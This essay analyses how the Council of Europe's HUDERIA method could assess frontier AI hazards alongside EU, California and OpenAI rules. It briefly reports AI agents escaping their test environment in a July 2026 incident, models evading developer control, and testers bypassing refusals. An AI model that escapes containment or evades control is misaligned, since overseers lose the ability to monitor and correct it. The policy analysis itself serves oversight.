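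The developer does not know how much risk people would accept, or in return for what. That is a political question, which elected governments normally answer. In its explanatory report on the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe suggests ways for states to consult the public on AI, including citizen juries, public hearings and deliberative polling, in which a sample of the public discusses an issue before giving its opinion. A citizen jury could consider whether to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of ten million deaths in return for faster drug research. But the jury would represent one country, while the epidemic could spread to all of them. HUDERIA also treats engagement as a source of information, so the developer would be free to ignore the jury's answer.

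People not yet born meet the criteria for inclusion better than anyone, because they have no influence over the system and any lasting harm would fall on them. The Council of Europe includes them in its guidance on scope but not in the steps for engagement.

A team could appoint someone to argue on behalf of future people. Wales has a public official with a similar job, the Future Generations Commissioner, though the role concerns Welsh public bodies and not AI companies. The representative could easily judge whether future people would want to inherit a ruined society. It would be much harder to judge a model that leads to cures now but leaves behind a small, permanent danger, and nobody could check whether the representative had weighed the two as future people would. The appointment would at least make somebody responsible for raising the issue.

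### What engagement finds that tests miss

The case for engaging people who know how a disaster would unfold is stronger. The stakeholder analysis covers groups that may affect a system as well as those it may affect. The Council of Europe's explanatory report also includes outside technical experts and civil society among the relevant perspectives. For System C, the team could invite hospital managers, laboratory suppliers and public health officials.

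A capability test can show that a model corrects a novice's mistakes in growing a virus, but not whether suppliers check who is buying the equipment or how many weeks a region's laboratories would need to identify an unusual outbreak. Findings about the suppliers could change the probability rating, and findings about the laboratories could change the scope.

The same applies to gradual harm. A test of a drafting tool for courts might show that its accuracy had improved, while a clerk could tell the assessor that the judges had stopped opening the case files. For a new grid-control system, the engineers would know whether anyone could still restart a power station by hand.

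The positionality reflection could also be useful at a frontier developer. Staff may own shares in the company, and many will have joined because they believe in the technology. A team that recorded these facts would have a good reason to ask outsiders for their own estimates of the probability of a catastrophe.

Engagement is less suitable for finding out what a model can do, because most participants cannot test it. It can also conflict with secrecy, since a detailed public account of how a model helps make a pathogen would also help attackers. The Council of Europe asks for published findings only "where appropriate", so a developer could show the details to a small group of experts bound by confidentiality. But the developer would have to choose the experts itself, which would make their approval less convincing.

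### Which mitigation measures remain

The Council of Europe suggests basing the mitigation plan on a four-level "mitigation hierarchy". The preferred option is to avoid the harm by changing the system, or how the team builds or deploys it. The next is to mitigate the harm, which means minimising it, and the third is to restore the people affected to their earlier situation or something equivalent. The last is to compensate them, in money or otherwise, when nothing else is possible or effective. Before deployment, the team mostly chooses between avoiding and mitigating, because nobody has yet suffered harm. Later, several levels may apply at once.

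The table applies the levels to the three invented systems.

| Harm | Avoid | Mitigate | Restore | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrongful refusals of benefits | Keep officials in charge of refusals | Check doubtful cases by hand | Pay the arrears | Pay for debts and lost housing |
| B: election result changed | Do not sell the chatbot to campaigns | Limit how many voters it contacts | Hold the vote again, if a court orders it | Little that would make up for years of unfair government |
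| C: epidemic | Remove the dangerous ability, or do not build or release the model | Refuse dangerous requests and check customers | Treat the survivors | Pay bereaved families, if anyone can |

Restoration is impossible for people who die in the epidemic, and compensation would do little for their families. Paying €100,000 for each of ten million deaths would take €1 trillion, far more than any company keeps in cash. Families could also collect the money only if courts and banks still worked.

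Whether a harm can be reversed should change how far a team relies on mitigation. If System A's checks fail, the agency can still pay the arrears, but if System C's safeguards fail, little can be done to repair the harm. The Council of Europe prefers avoidance for every kind of harm and does not strengthen that preference when restoration is impossible. A developer could add its own rule that the plan for an irreversible harm must either avoid it or explain why the developer accepts the remaining risk.

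An assessment would also need to distinguish measures that avoid a harm from those that only mitigate it. A useful test is whether the harm becomes possible again if the measure fails. By this test, training a model to refuse questions about pathogens is mitigation, because a user who gets past the refusals can still access the model's knowledge. A developer might nevertheless call it avoidance, since the training changes the system itself. Keeping the model's weights private is also mitigation. Leaving the relevant research out of the training data comes closer to avoidance, though a user might supply the missing papers.

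The Methodology's sample layout for the results has no column for the risk that remains after mitigation. A reader who sees "high" next to "refusals and customer checks" cannot tell whether the chance of an epidemic is now 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2,000,000. For catastrophic hazards, that column and a compulsory return to the zero questions would probably be the most useful additions to the plan.

### Remedies after a catastrophe

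The mitigation plan also covers access to remedies. The team considers which accountability mechanisms already exist, documents the system, and gives people information they can use in legal proceedings. Domestic and international law determine whether a court can order restoration or compensation.

Article 14 of the Framework Convention requires remedies for human rights violations to be accessible and effective. According to the Council of Europe, an effective remedy must be able to put the situation right directly, which no remedy can do for someone who has died. Bereaved families could still seek compensation, a finding of responsibility or an order that the company involved change its conduct.

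Even these would be difficult to obtain after an attacker used a model. One of the Convention's information duties applies to decisions that an AI system has made or substantially informed, such as a refused benefit, but no system makes a decision about the victims of an epidemic. Their families would have to show that the attacker used a particular model and that it made a difference, probably with logs that only the developer has. States may also limit the information they release for security reasons, and instructions for making a pathogen are an obvious example.

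Much of the useful work therefore has to be done before the disaster. A developer can keep its logs for long enough, decide which authorities may see them and arrange funds to compensate victims. Many countries already require operators of nuclear power stations to hold insurance or other funds in case of an accident.

A complaint before the disaster could do more, because it might prevent deaths. The Council of Europe notes that public interest organisations can bring complaints in some situations if national law allows it. But the remedies in Article 14 are for violations of human rights, and a company could reply that a risk is not yet a violation. Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty gives states positive duties to regulate private companies, including duties to take preventive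 measures against the risk of harm. An organisation might therefore have a better case against a government that failed to regulate a developer than against the developer itself.

### Review without fixed triggers

The changes that call for a new look at the assessment include, according to the Council of Europe, changes in the system's data, design and techniques, as well as in law and in how people behave. Its own announcement of the Methodology, which the foundation ICT4Peace reprinted, made this sound strict: the Council of Europe wrote there that the method "requires regular reassessments". In the Methodology itself, users choose the thresholds and triggers. The Council of Europe offers four principles that they could consider:

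- Review should be continual.
- The team should plan for it in every phase until the system's retirement.
- It should respond to how people use the system, including new kinds of misuse.
- It may need to be more frequent where things change quickly.

For a benefits office, a review every year and another after any change in the law could be enough. A frontier developer needs to set review triggers in advance, because its model changes constantly and there is always a commercial reason to postpone a review. Frontier developers already set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. The triggers below are illustrative.

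| Trigger | Example | What waits for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model passes a set score on a test of advice about growing viruses | Wider release |
| Access | Agents get internet access or permission to work unsupervised for days | The new access |
| Irreversible step | The developer plans to publish the weights | Publication |
| Incident | An agent leaves its test environment, whether or not it does any damage | Further tests of that kind |
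| Outside event | Someone publishes a way around the model's safeguards | Access to the abilities in question |
| Time | Three months have passed since the last review | The next release |

The last column matters as much as the first because, if nothing has to wait, the company can release the model before the review is finished. A review is useless once the weights have been published.

In the July 2026 incident, the trigger for agents leaving their test environment would have stopped the tests in late May, when staff saw agents get out, well before the attack on Hugging Face. This is partly hindsight, and a company that halted work after every odd observation would soon start ignoring its own rule. But the trigger doesn't require anyone to understand the significance of what the agents are doing, only to report that they got out.

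People may be afraid to report. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, proposed an article requiring states to protect whistleblowers who reveal activities that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The adopted treaty has no such article.

The lists of risks need reviewing too. The Turing Institute's *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* states that sudden breakthroughs and rapid gains in existing technology could create unexpected risks, and that the framework would need regular reassessment. A developer that repeats COBRA every three months with the same 34 questions will keep missing any risk they don't cover.

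### Article 16(4) and the power to stop

Up to this point, the decisions belong to the team, which usually works for the developer or deployer. Article 16(4) of the Framework Convention requires each state party to assess the need for a moratorium (a temporary halt), a ban or another appropriate measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

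Stoyanova calls the duty to consider a ban procedural, because a state must assess the need for one but need not impose it. According to the Council of Europe, each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and how to respond. The duty covers only uses that a state already considers incompatible, so it doesn't apply to hazards that a government has never thought about.

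In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe adds that states should consider a moratorium or ban only when a use poses an unacceptable risk, because the step is so grave. They may first examine whether any measure could reduce the risk. They should review the restriction and be able to lift it, for example once the risk has fallen far enough. The Council also stresses the importance of public consultation.

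Earlier drafts went further on bans, according to Stoyanova, who traces the changes through the published versions. The first draft, of June 2022, would have banned certain systems directly and provided for a ban when a state identified an unacceptable risk that it had no other way to reduce. It would also have let national supervisory authorities start procedures leading to a ban. The revised draft of January 2023 contained none of these provisions. The negotiations were confidential, so the reasons are unknown.

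In April 2024, the Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee tried to restore some of the treaty's strength. According to Ævarsdóttir, its proposed wording would have required states to "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban or limitations" on uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States would then have had the means to stop such a use before the need arose. The treaty that ministers adopted the following month kept the duty to assess the need for such measures.

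Stoyanova argues that a treaty without defined risk levels does not necessarily impose weaker obligations than the EU AI Act, whose high-risk category has ambiguous exceptions that let systems escape it. A general duty can also cover hazards that nobody had thought of when the treaty was written, whereas a list of prohibited practices covers only what is on it.

For frontier models, the more serious limit is that Article 16(4) applies to uses of AI. A state could ban the use of AI to design pathogens, which is already a crime in most places if the purpose is to make a weapon. But the hazard arises earlier, when a developer trains a model that can design them or publishes its weights. It is doubtful whether either counts as a use, and the Convention excludes much research and all national defence. A ban in one country would also do little about an epidemic that started in another.

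HUDERIA could give a state the evidence it needs, since a team that abandons a system at triage applies nearly the same test of incompatibility. But the team has no duty to tell the government, so if it rejects a model as too dangerous, a competitor may build a similar one without the authorities learning of the finding.

Article 16(4) does not yet bind any state, because the Convention is not in force. States can already ban uses of AI under their own laws, and the EU has done so. Its AI Act prohibits practices such as social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people on their behaviour and treat them badly as a result. These prohibitions predate the EU's ratification, and none concerns a model's ability to help someone cause mass deaths. The EU has declared that it will apply the Convention to companies through the AI Act, so it may well cite the same prohibitions in response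 to Article 16(4) once the Convention takes effect.

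## Using HUDERIA alongside rules written for frontier models

So far, most activity around HUDERIA has been training courses and meetings about the method itself, so it would give a government or developer little evidence about a frontier model. The rules that deal with frontier models come mainly from the EU, a few US states and the developers. They cover several hazards that HUDERIA's lists miss, but they also have gaps.

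### Who has used HUDERIA

The first HUDERIA Academy, a training course in Strasbourg from 16 to 18 June 2025, had about 90 participants, including government officials, lawyers, technologists and civil society representatives. At a smaller meeting planned for 19 and 20 June, the HUDERIA Platform, 20 to 25 technical experts were to comment on how practical the method is for people who build and deploy AI. The Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025) announced both events. Poland's data protection authority, UODO, sent a senior official to the course, according to its *HUDERIA Academy* (2025).

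Platform II met on 12 and 13 February 2026 and discussed the COBRA Resources, documentation, grievance mechanisms and the needs of private companies. It met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* lists the topics but gives no conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a frontier developer attended or what it thought of the method.

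The 2026 academies were for particular professions. The Council of Europe prepared the health academy with its own biomedicine committee and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states (Council of Europe, *Draft Meeting Report*, 2026). The academy for local authorities, planned for Paris in November, was to try the method on one high-priority local use of AI and train 30 to 40 specialists (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Local Authorities*). In its call for applications, the Council of Europe explained that many smaller municipalities lack the capacity to understand and govern AI.

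Ukraine has gone furthest in applying HUDERIA to real products. The main account comes from Leslie and Klymchuk, in *From Treaty to Practice*. Leslie helped to develop HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister, so neither is a neutral observer. The Ministry of Digital Transformation ran the pilot in 2024 and 2025 and gave each company a mentor with legal knowledge. The companies assessed:

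- a video analytics platform
- assistive technologies for people managing autism and recovering from trauma
- a career-planning tool
- a fitness app that uses computer vision
- a tool that fills out doctors' reports
- a platform for analysing open-source intelligence, meaning information from public sources

Some of these products may run on a general-purpose model, but each has a fairly definite job. The companies wanted guidance on complying with the EU AI Act alongside HUDERIA, basic training in human rights, and more examples of how severe a harm is for different groups. The request for examples fits the studies of AI risk ratings, in which people often disagreed about severity. Leslie and Klymchuk summarise this feedback but reproduce none of the assessments, so readers cannot check whether the makers of the video and intelligence platforms recorded any harm to democracy.

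In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to its AI sandbox, a programme in which companies develop products with expert support. A further project covers Ukraine and Moldova. The Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* describes it as the first large-scale national application of HUDERIA, with simplified tools and an AI-assisted prototype for evaluating systems. In April 2026 the Council of Europe's technology committee, CDNET, admitted 34 organisations as observers, several of which told it that they use, implement or draw on HUDERIA. The Council of Europe does not name them or record what they had assessed.

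A search found no published HUDERIA assessment of a general-purpose model. A developer may have done one privately, but others can't learn from it. The claim that HUDERIA suits every kind of AI system therefore remains publicly untested for frontier models.

### What brings the frontier rules into play

Using HUDERIA is voluntary, while the rules for frontier models apply when a model or its developer passes a threshold.

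The EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them, though its provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also add a model below that threshold to the class, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

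California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. The specialised protein-design model described earlier might need only 10^23 operations and fall below both, although it could help someone make a toxin.

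Developers' own rules usually depend on what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, with a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. A model reaches High in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. The help is measured against the tools available in 2021, because each new model might seem only slightly more dangerous if compared with the one before it. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI can rewrite the framework at any time, so these levels apply only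 to this version.

Unlike HUDERIA, rules written for frontier models don't require anyone to imagine a harmful use before looking for a dangerous ability, because a compute threshold or a capability test triggers the scrutiny. But these triggers cover only training compute or a short list of abilities, so they can miss an ordinary model that could do great damage if every court in a country relied on it.

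### What counts as harm

The EU definition of systemic risk is broad and sets no minimum number of deaths. It covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model.

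California's definition has numbers. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
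- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The death threshold is low for a rule about catastrophic hazards. A hazard that could kill 51 people counts, as does one that could kill everyone. But a model that contributed to one death in each of 1,000 incidents would not meet the threshold, which applies to each incident separately.

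OpenAI sets a higher threshold for severe harm of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the risk is also plausible, measurable, "net new" compared with 2021, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. The last condition is close to HUDERIA's reversibility, but OpenAI uses it to decide which risks to track, whereas a HUDERIA assessor rates reversibility after the risks have been chosen.

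HUDERIA sets no minimum severity for the harms it covers, so an assessment can include both a wrongly refused benefit and an epidemic. The method's difficulty is in distinguishing between them. The California and OpenAI thresholds avoid this difficulty by excluding harms like the refused benefit.

### Evidence and consequences

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

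A signatory begins by identifying its model's systemic risks, which always include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, it tests the model and works out how the harm could come about. It then estimates the harm's probability and severity and compares the result with risk levels it has set in advance. It goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Outside evaluators take part unless the signatory has a specified reason to do without them.

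The Code leaves much of how to test models open. ITPro reports that the AI Office has hired a consortium to fill part of this gap for cybersecurity. The consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory will build evaluation tools and assess models on demand. This could lead to compulsory technical audits before developers deploy very capable models in the EU.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California's law relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, but the law gives the state no power to block a release. The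 law also protects employees who report dangers, which the Framework Convention does not.

The duty on internal use matters for cases like the July 2026 incident, in which a HUDERIA assessor would probably have recorded no deployment. The California law requires a developer to assess whether a model it uses internally could get around its controls, even if the model has no customers.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. No outsider can enforce the framework itself, although California law penalises large developers that don't follow their published frameworks.

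### The EU's nearest equivalent to HUDERIA

The assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act looks much more like HUDERIA than any of these. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must carry it out before first using certain high-risk systems. Each one describes:

1. the process in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose
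2. how long and how often it will use it
3. the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them
5. the arrangements for human oversight
6. what it will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. HUDERIA covers all six items, and a team that had finished COBRA and a mitigation plan could fill in most of an Article 27 assessment from its notes. Article 27 is therefore the easiest place to use HUDERIA and the EU AI Act together. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reports that the rules for high-risk uses such as education, employment and border control will apply from 2 December 2027. Those rules should include Article 27.

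Article 27 does little to address catastrophic hazards. It starts from a system's intended purpose, so it fits general-purpose models poorly, as COBRA does. It also exempts systems that operate critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, presumably because these raise questions of safety more than of rights. But a failure in one of these systems could kill more people than a failure in any other use on the Act's high-risk list.

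The Article 27 assessment is also narrower than HUDERIA on institutions. A court that buys a drafting tool must list the people at risk and the harms to them, but none of the six items requires it to consider judicial independence. The Act classes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or people's votes as high-risk, which would probably include the persuasive chatbot described earlier. However, a political party is not a public body and usually doesn't provide public services, so a campaign that used the chatbot would probably have no duty to assess it under Article 27.

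| Instrument | What brings it into play | Harm that counts | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | A team decides to use it | Any harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Whatever the team thinks suitable | The team decides whether to stop, mitigate or go ahead |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | Large-scale harm specific to the most advanced capabilities | Model tests, risk estimates, outside evaluators | Fines, restriction or recall |
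| California law | 10^26 training operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The developer's own assessments and published framework | Penalties up to $1 million per violation |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | The model reaches a capability level | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Capability tests and expert judgement | Safeguards before release, or during development |
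| AI Act, Article 27 | First use of certain high-risk systems by certain deployers | Harm to particular categories of people | The deployer's own description | Notice to a national authority |

### Courts, elections and concentration of power

California's definition does not cover harm to institutions. If a group used AI agents to take over a state without killing anyone, the takeover would not meet the death threshold and probably would not meet the property threshold. It could meet the death threshold if enough people were killed, but the model would still have to contribute in one of the three listed ways. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could not qualify, because it does not happen in a single incident.

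OpenAI's framework used to cover part of this subject. Its first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a separate category. The April 2025 version dropped that category, and OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules on how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The change is defensible because persuasion may rarely cause severe harm all at once, and its effects faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But the document in which OpenAI commits itself to safeguards now has no category that concerns elections.

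The EU rules come much closer. Every signatory of the Code must assess harmful manipulation, which covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions, and the Code mentions the danger to democratic processes. Signatories must also consider whether their model poses other systemic risks, and the examples include democratic processes and the concentration of power. A provider that took this requirement seriously could record the replacement of a country's officials by AI agents as a risk.

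It is doubtful that the provider would have to, because a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Judges with a long backlog can stop reading even a mediocre model's drafts if the drafts are good enough. The provider could fairly argue that the harm comes from how courts use the tool, and that an older model would cause it too. This argument is weaker for AI agents that run a ministry, since only very capable models could replace most of its staff.

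HUDERIA goes further in four respects. An assessor may record harm to a court or a parliament without showing that it depends on an advanced capability or passes a threshold. The "big picture" questions about cumulative effects cover many similar systems together, whereas a provider under the Code mainly assesses its own model. The mitigation plan includes remedies for the people harmed. A team may bring in people outside the company who know the institution, such as judges or auditors. The obvious weakness is that none of this is compulsory, but a developer that wanted to examine its effect on institutions would get more help from HUDERIA than from the other instruments.

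### A combined procedure

The Council of Europe lists compatibility with other frameworks among HUDERIA's principal objectives, including the AI Act's two kinds of assessment, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the work of several standards bodies. It has not yet shown how to achieve this. The Council of Europe says CDNET was still discussing what "interoperability" meant when it met in April 2026. Leslie and Klymchuk call for tables that match HUDERIA's questions to legal duties.

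An assessor can try this under the existing text, which lets users reorder the elements and cite outside assessments as support. The steps below stay within those limits, but they are a proposal and no committee has adopted them.

1. **Test the model before starting COBRA.** The developer measures its dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, against a fixed baseline such as a novice with a search engine. It also records which abilities it has not tested.
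2. **Turn each result into a COBRA entry.** The assessor writes down who could use the ability, who could suffer, and which safeguards stand in the way. The natural place is question C.6.1, on malfunction and misuse. Internal testing gets its own entry as a context of use.
3. **Apply a severity-first rule at triage.** A hazard that could kill more than 50 people goes on to the full assessment, however unlikely it seems, if there are reasonable grounds for concern. An ability that nobody has tested goes back for testing and cannot count as unlikely.
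4. **Keep a separate list for harm to institutions.** Each entry names the institution, what it could lose, how the assessor would notice, and when the loss would become hard to reverse.
5. **Attach a decision and a recipient to every entry.** The decision states what must wait, such as a release or the publication of weights. The recipient is someone outside the team who can act on the finding.

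Suppose a developer follows these steps for a model trained using 2 × 10^26 operations. Novices with a search engine correct 20 per cent of the errors planted in a procedure for growing a virus, and novices with the model correct 65 per cent. Testers get past the model's refusals in 3 of 200 attempts. Justice ministries in four countries use the model to draft rulings, and two of the ministries have no other supplier.

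With the test results, the entry under C.6.1 can name an attacker (someone with basic laboratory training), a possible harm (an epidemic) and a weak point (refusals that fail 1.5 per cent of the time). The 34 questions about purpose and context would not provide this detail. An attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 1.5 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent. The developer would probably detect and block someone who tried that often, so the entry should also record how quickly it does so.

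If the assessor uses California's figure of 50 deaths, the developer can keep one list of hazards for both the state and HUDERIA. The assessor should not copy the rest of California's definition, because the single-incident condition and the three routes would exclude harms that HUDERIA can register. The rule would also cover the small protein-design model at triage, where its team could otherwise have stopped.

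Risks to institutions need their own list because of the severity-first rule. In a single ranking, the epidemic would always come above the courts, and a developer working down from the top might never get to the courts. The two risks also need different people. Biologists and security staff deal with the virus, while the dependence of two countries' courts on one supplier is for the ministries and their auditors to deal with, using facts that the developer supplies.

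The entries would also go to different recipients. In the EU, the virus entry belongs in the report to the AI Office. The courts entry could go there too, since it is one of the other risks the Code has providers consider, but a national audit office or an association of judges might make better use of it. Each ministry would also receive the developer's answers on design and testing, so it could complete its own part of the assessment and, in an EU country, its Article 27 assessment.

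The procedure still works poorly where the evidence is weak. No established test shows whether a model would help a leader rule without officials, so step 1 would produce nothing and the entry would rest on judgement. A developer could also define its tests so narrowly that the model always passes. Outside evaluators reduce this problem under the Code, but HUDERIA does not require them.

### Does this overload a light tool?

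HUDERIA is supposed to be easy to use, and CDNET members stressed in April 2026 that it should be practical for small and medium-sized companies, according to the Council of Europe. A town hall might reasonably stop using the guidance if it included instructions on testing for pathogens. Even without such material, the companies in the Ukrainian pilot needed mentors and a presentation on basic human rights.

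The objection is much weaker if the steps go into a supplement for organisations that train or substantially modify general-purpose models, rather than into the general lists. One question at the start of COBRA would identify these organisations. Frontier developers already run most of these tests for other reasons, so their extra work would be writing up the results as COBRA entries and producing the list for institutions. A town hall would skip steps 1 and 2 and ask its supplier for the results.

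A harder version of the objection is that catastrophic risks may draw attention away from ordinary harms. Rights assessments exist partly because companies overlook harms to poor and marginalised people, who rarely feature in disaster scenarios. If a developer's meeting begins with epidemics, biased visa decisions may get little discussion. Rules that rank risks by severity first make this worse. Listing catastrophic and ordinary harms separately would help, as would reserving some staff and time for likely, ordinary harms whatever else the team finds, though a company under pressure could ignore these measures too.

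### Are safety regulators better placed?

Another view is that catastrophic hazards should be left to bodies with laboratories and legal powers. A HUDERIA team cannot check a developer's claim about cyberattacks, whereas the AI Office will be able to commission tests from its consortium and can order a model off the market. Once a developer has reported a hazard to the AI Office, copying it into a voluntary assessment adds very little safety. It could even do harm if the company then cited its completed HUDERIA file as proof that it had dealt with the danger.

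Even some human rights bodies prefer a regulator. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended in September 2026 that a new statutory body should be able to test AI systems before they go on sale and withdraw risky ones. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, summarise the committee's concerns as discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of challenging decisions that people may not know AI influenced. The committee thus wants the regulator to be able to withdraw systems for reasons unrelated to mass death. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, writing for a law firm, doubt that one regulator could cover every sector, because it might not understand how hospitals or lawyers use AI.

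The case for having specialist regulators handle weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control is convincing where such regulators exist. But many countries that have signed the Framework Convention have no regulator with the power or expertise to test a frontier model, and the EU and California thresholds leave out small specialised models. In those cases, a HUDERIA assessment with capability tests may be the only one anyone does, which is better than nothing but much worse than an inspection.

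Safety regulators are less well placed to assess hazards to institutions. Experts in virology or network security have no special knowledge of whether judges still think for themselves. A national regulator may also answer to the government whose power is growing, which could make it reluctant to report that ministers can now rule without their officials. The AI Office has more distance from national governments because it belongs to the Commission, but it supervises models, and much of the danger to a court or a ministry comes from how the state uses them.

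A state could get some of the benefit without waiting for developers to volunteer. The Council of Europe reports that CDNET members showed strong interest in the planned procurement guidelines in April 2026. These could have every ministry that buys a frontier model require the results of the capability tests, the share of the ministry's work that would depend on the supplier, and a plan for carrying on without that supplier. A developer that wants a contract is less likely to ignore its conditions than to ignore a voluntary method.
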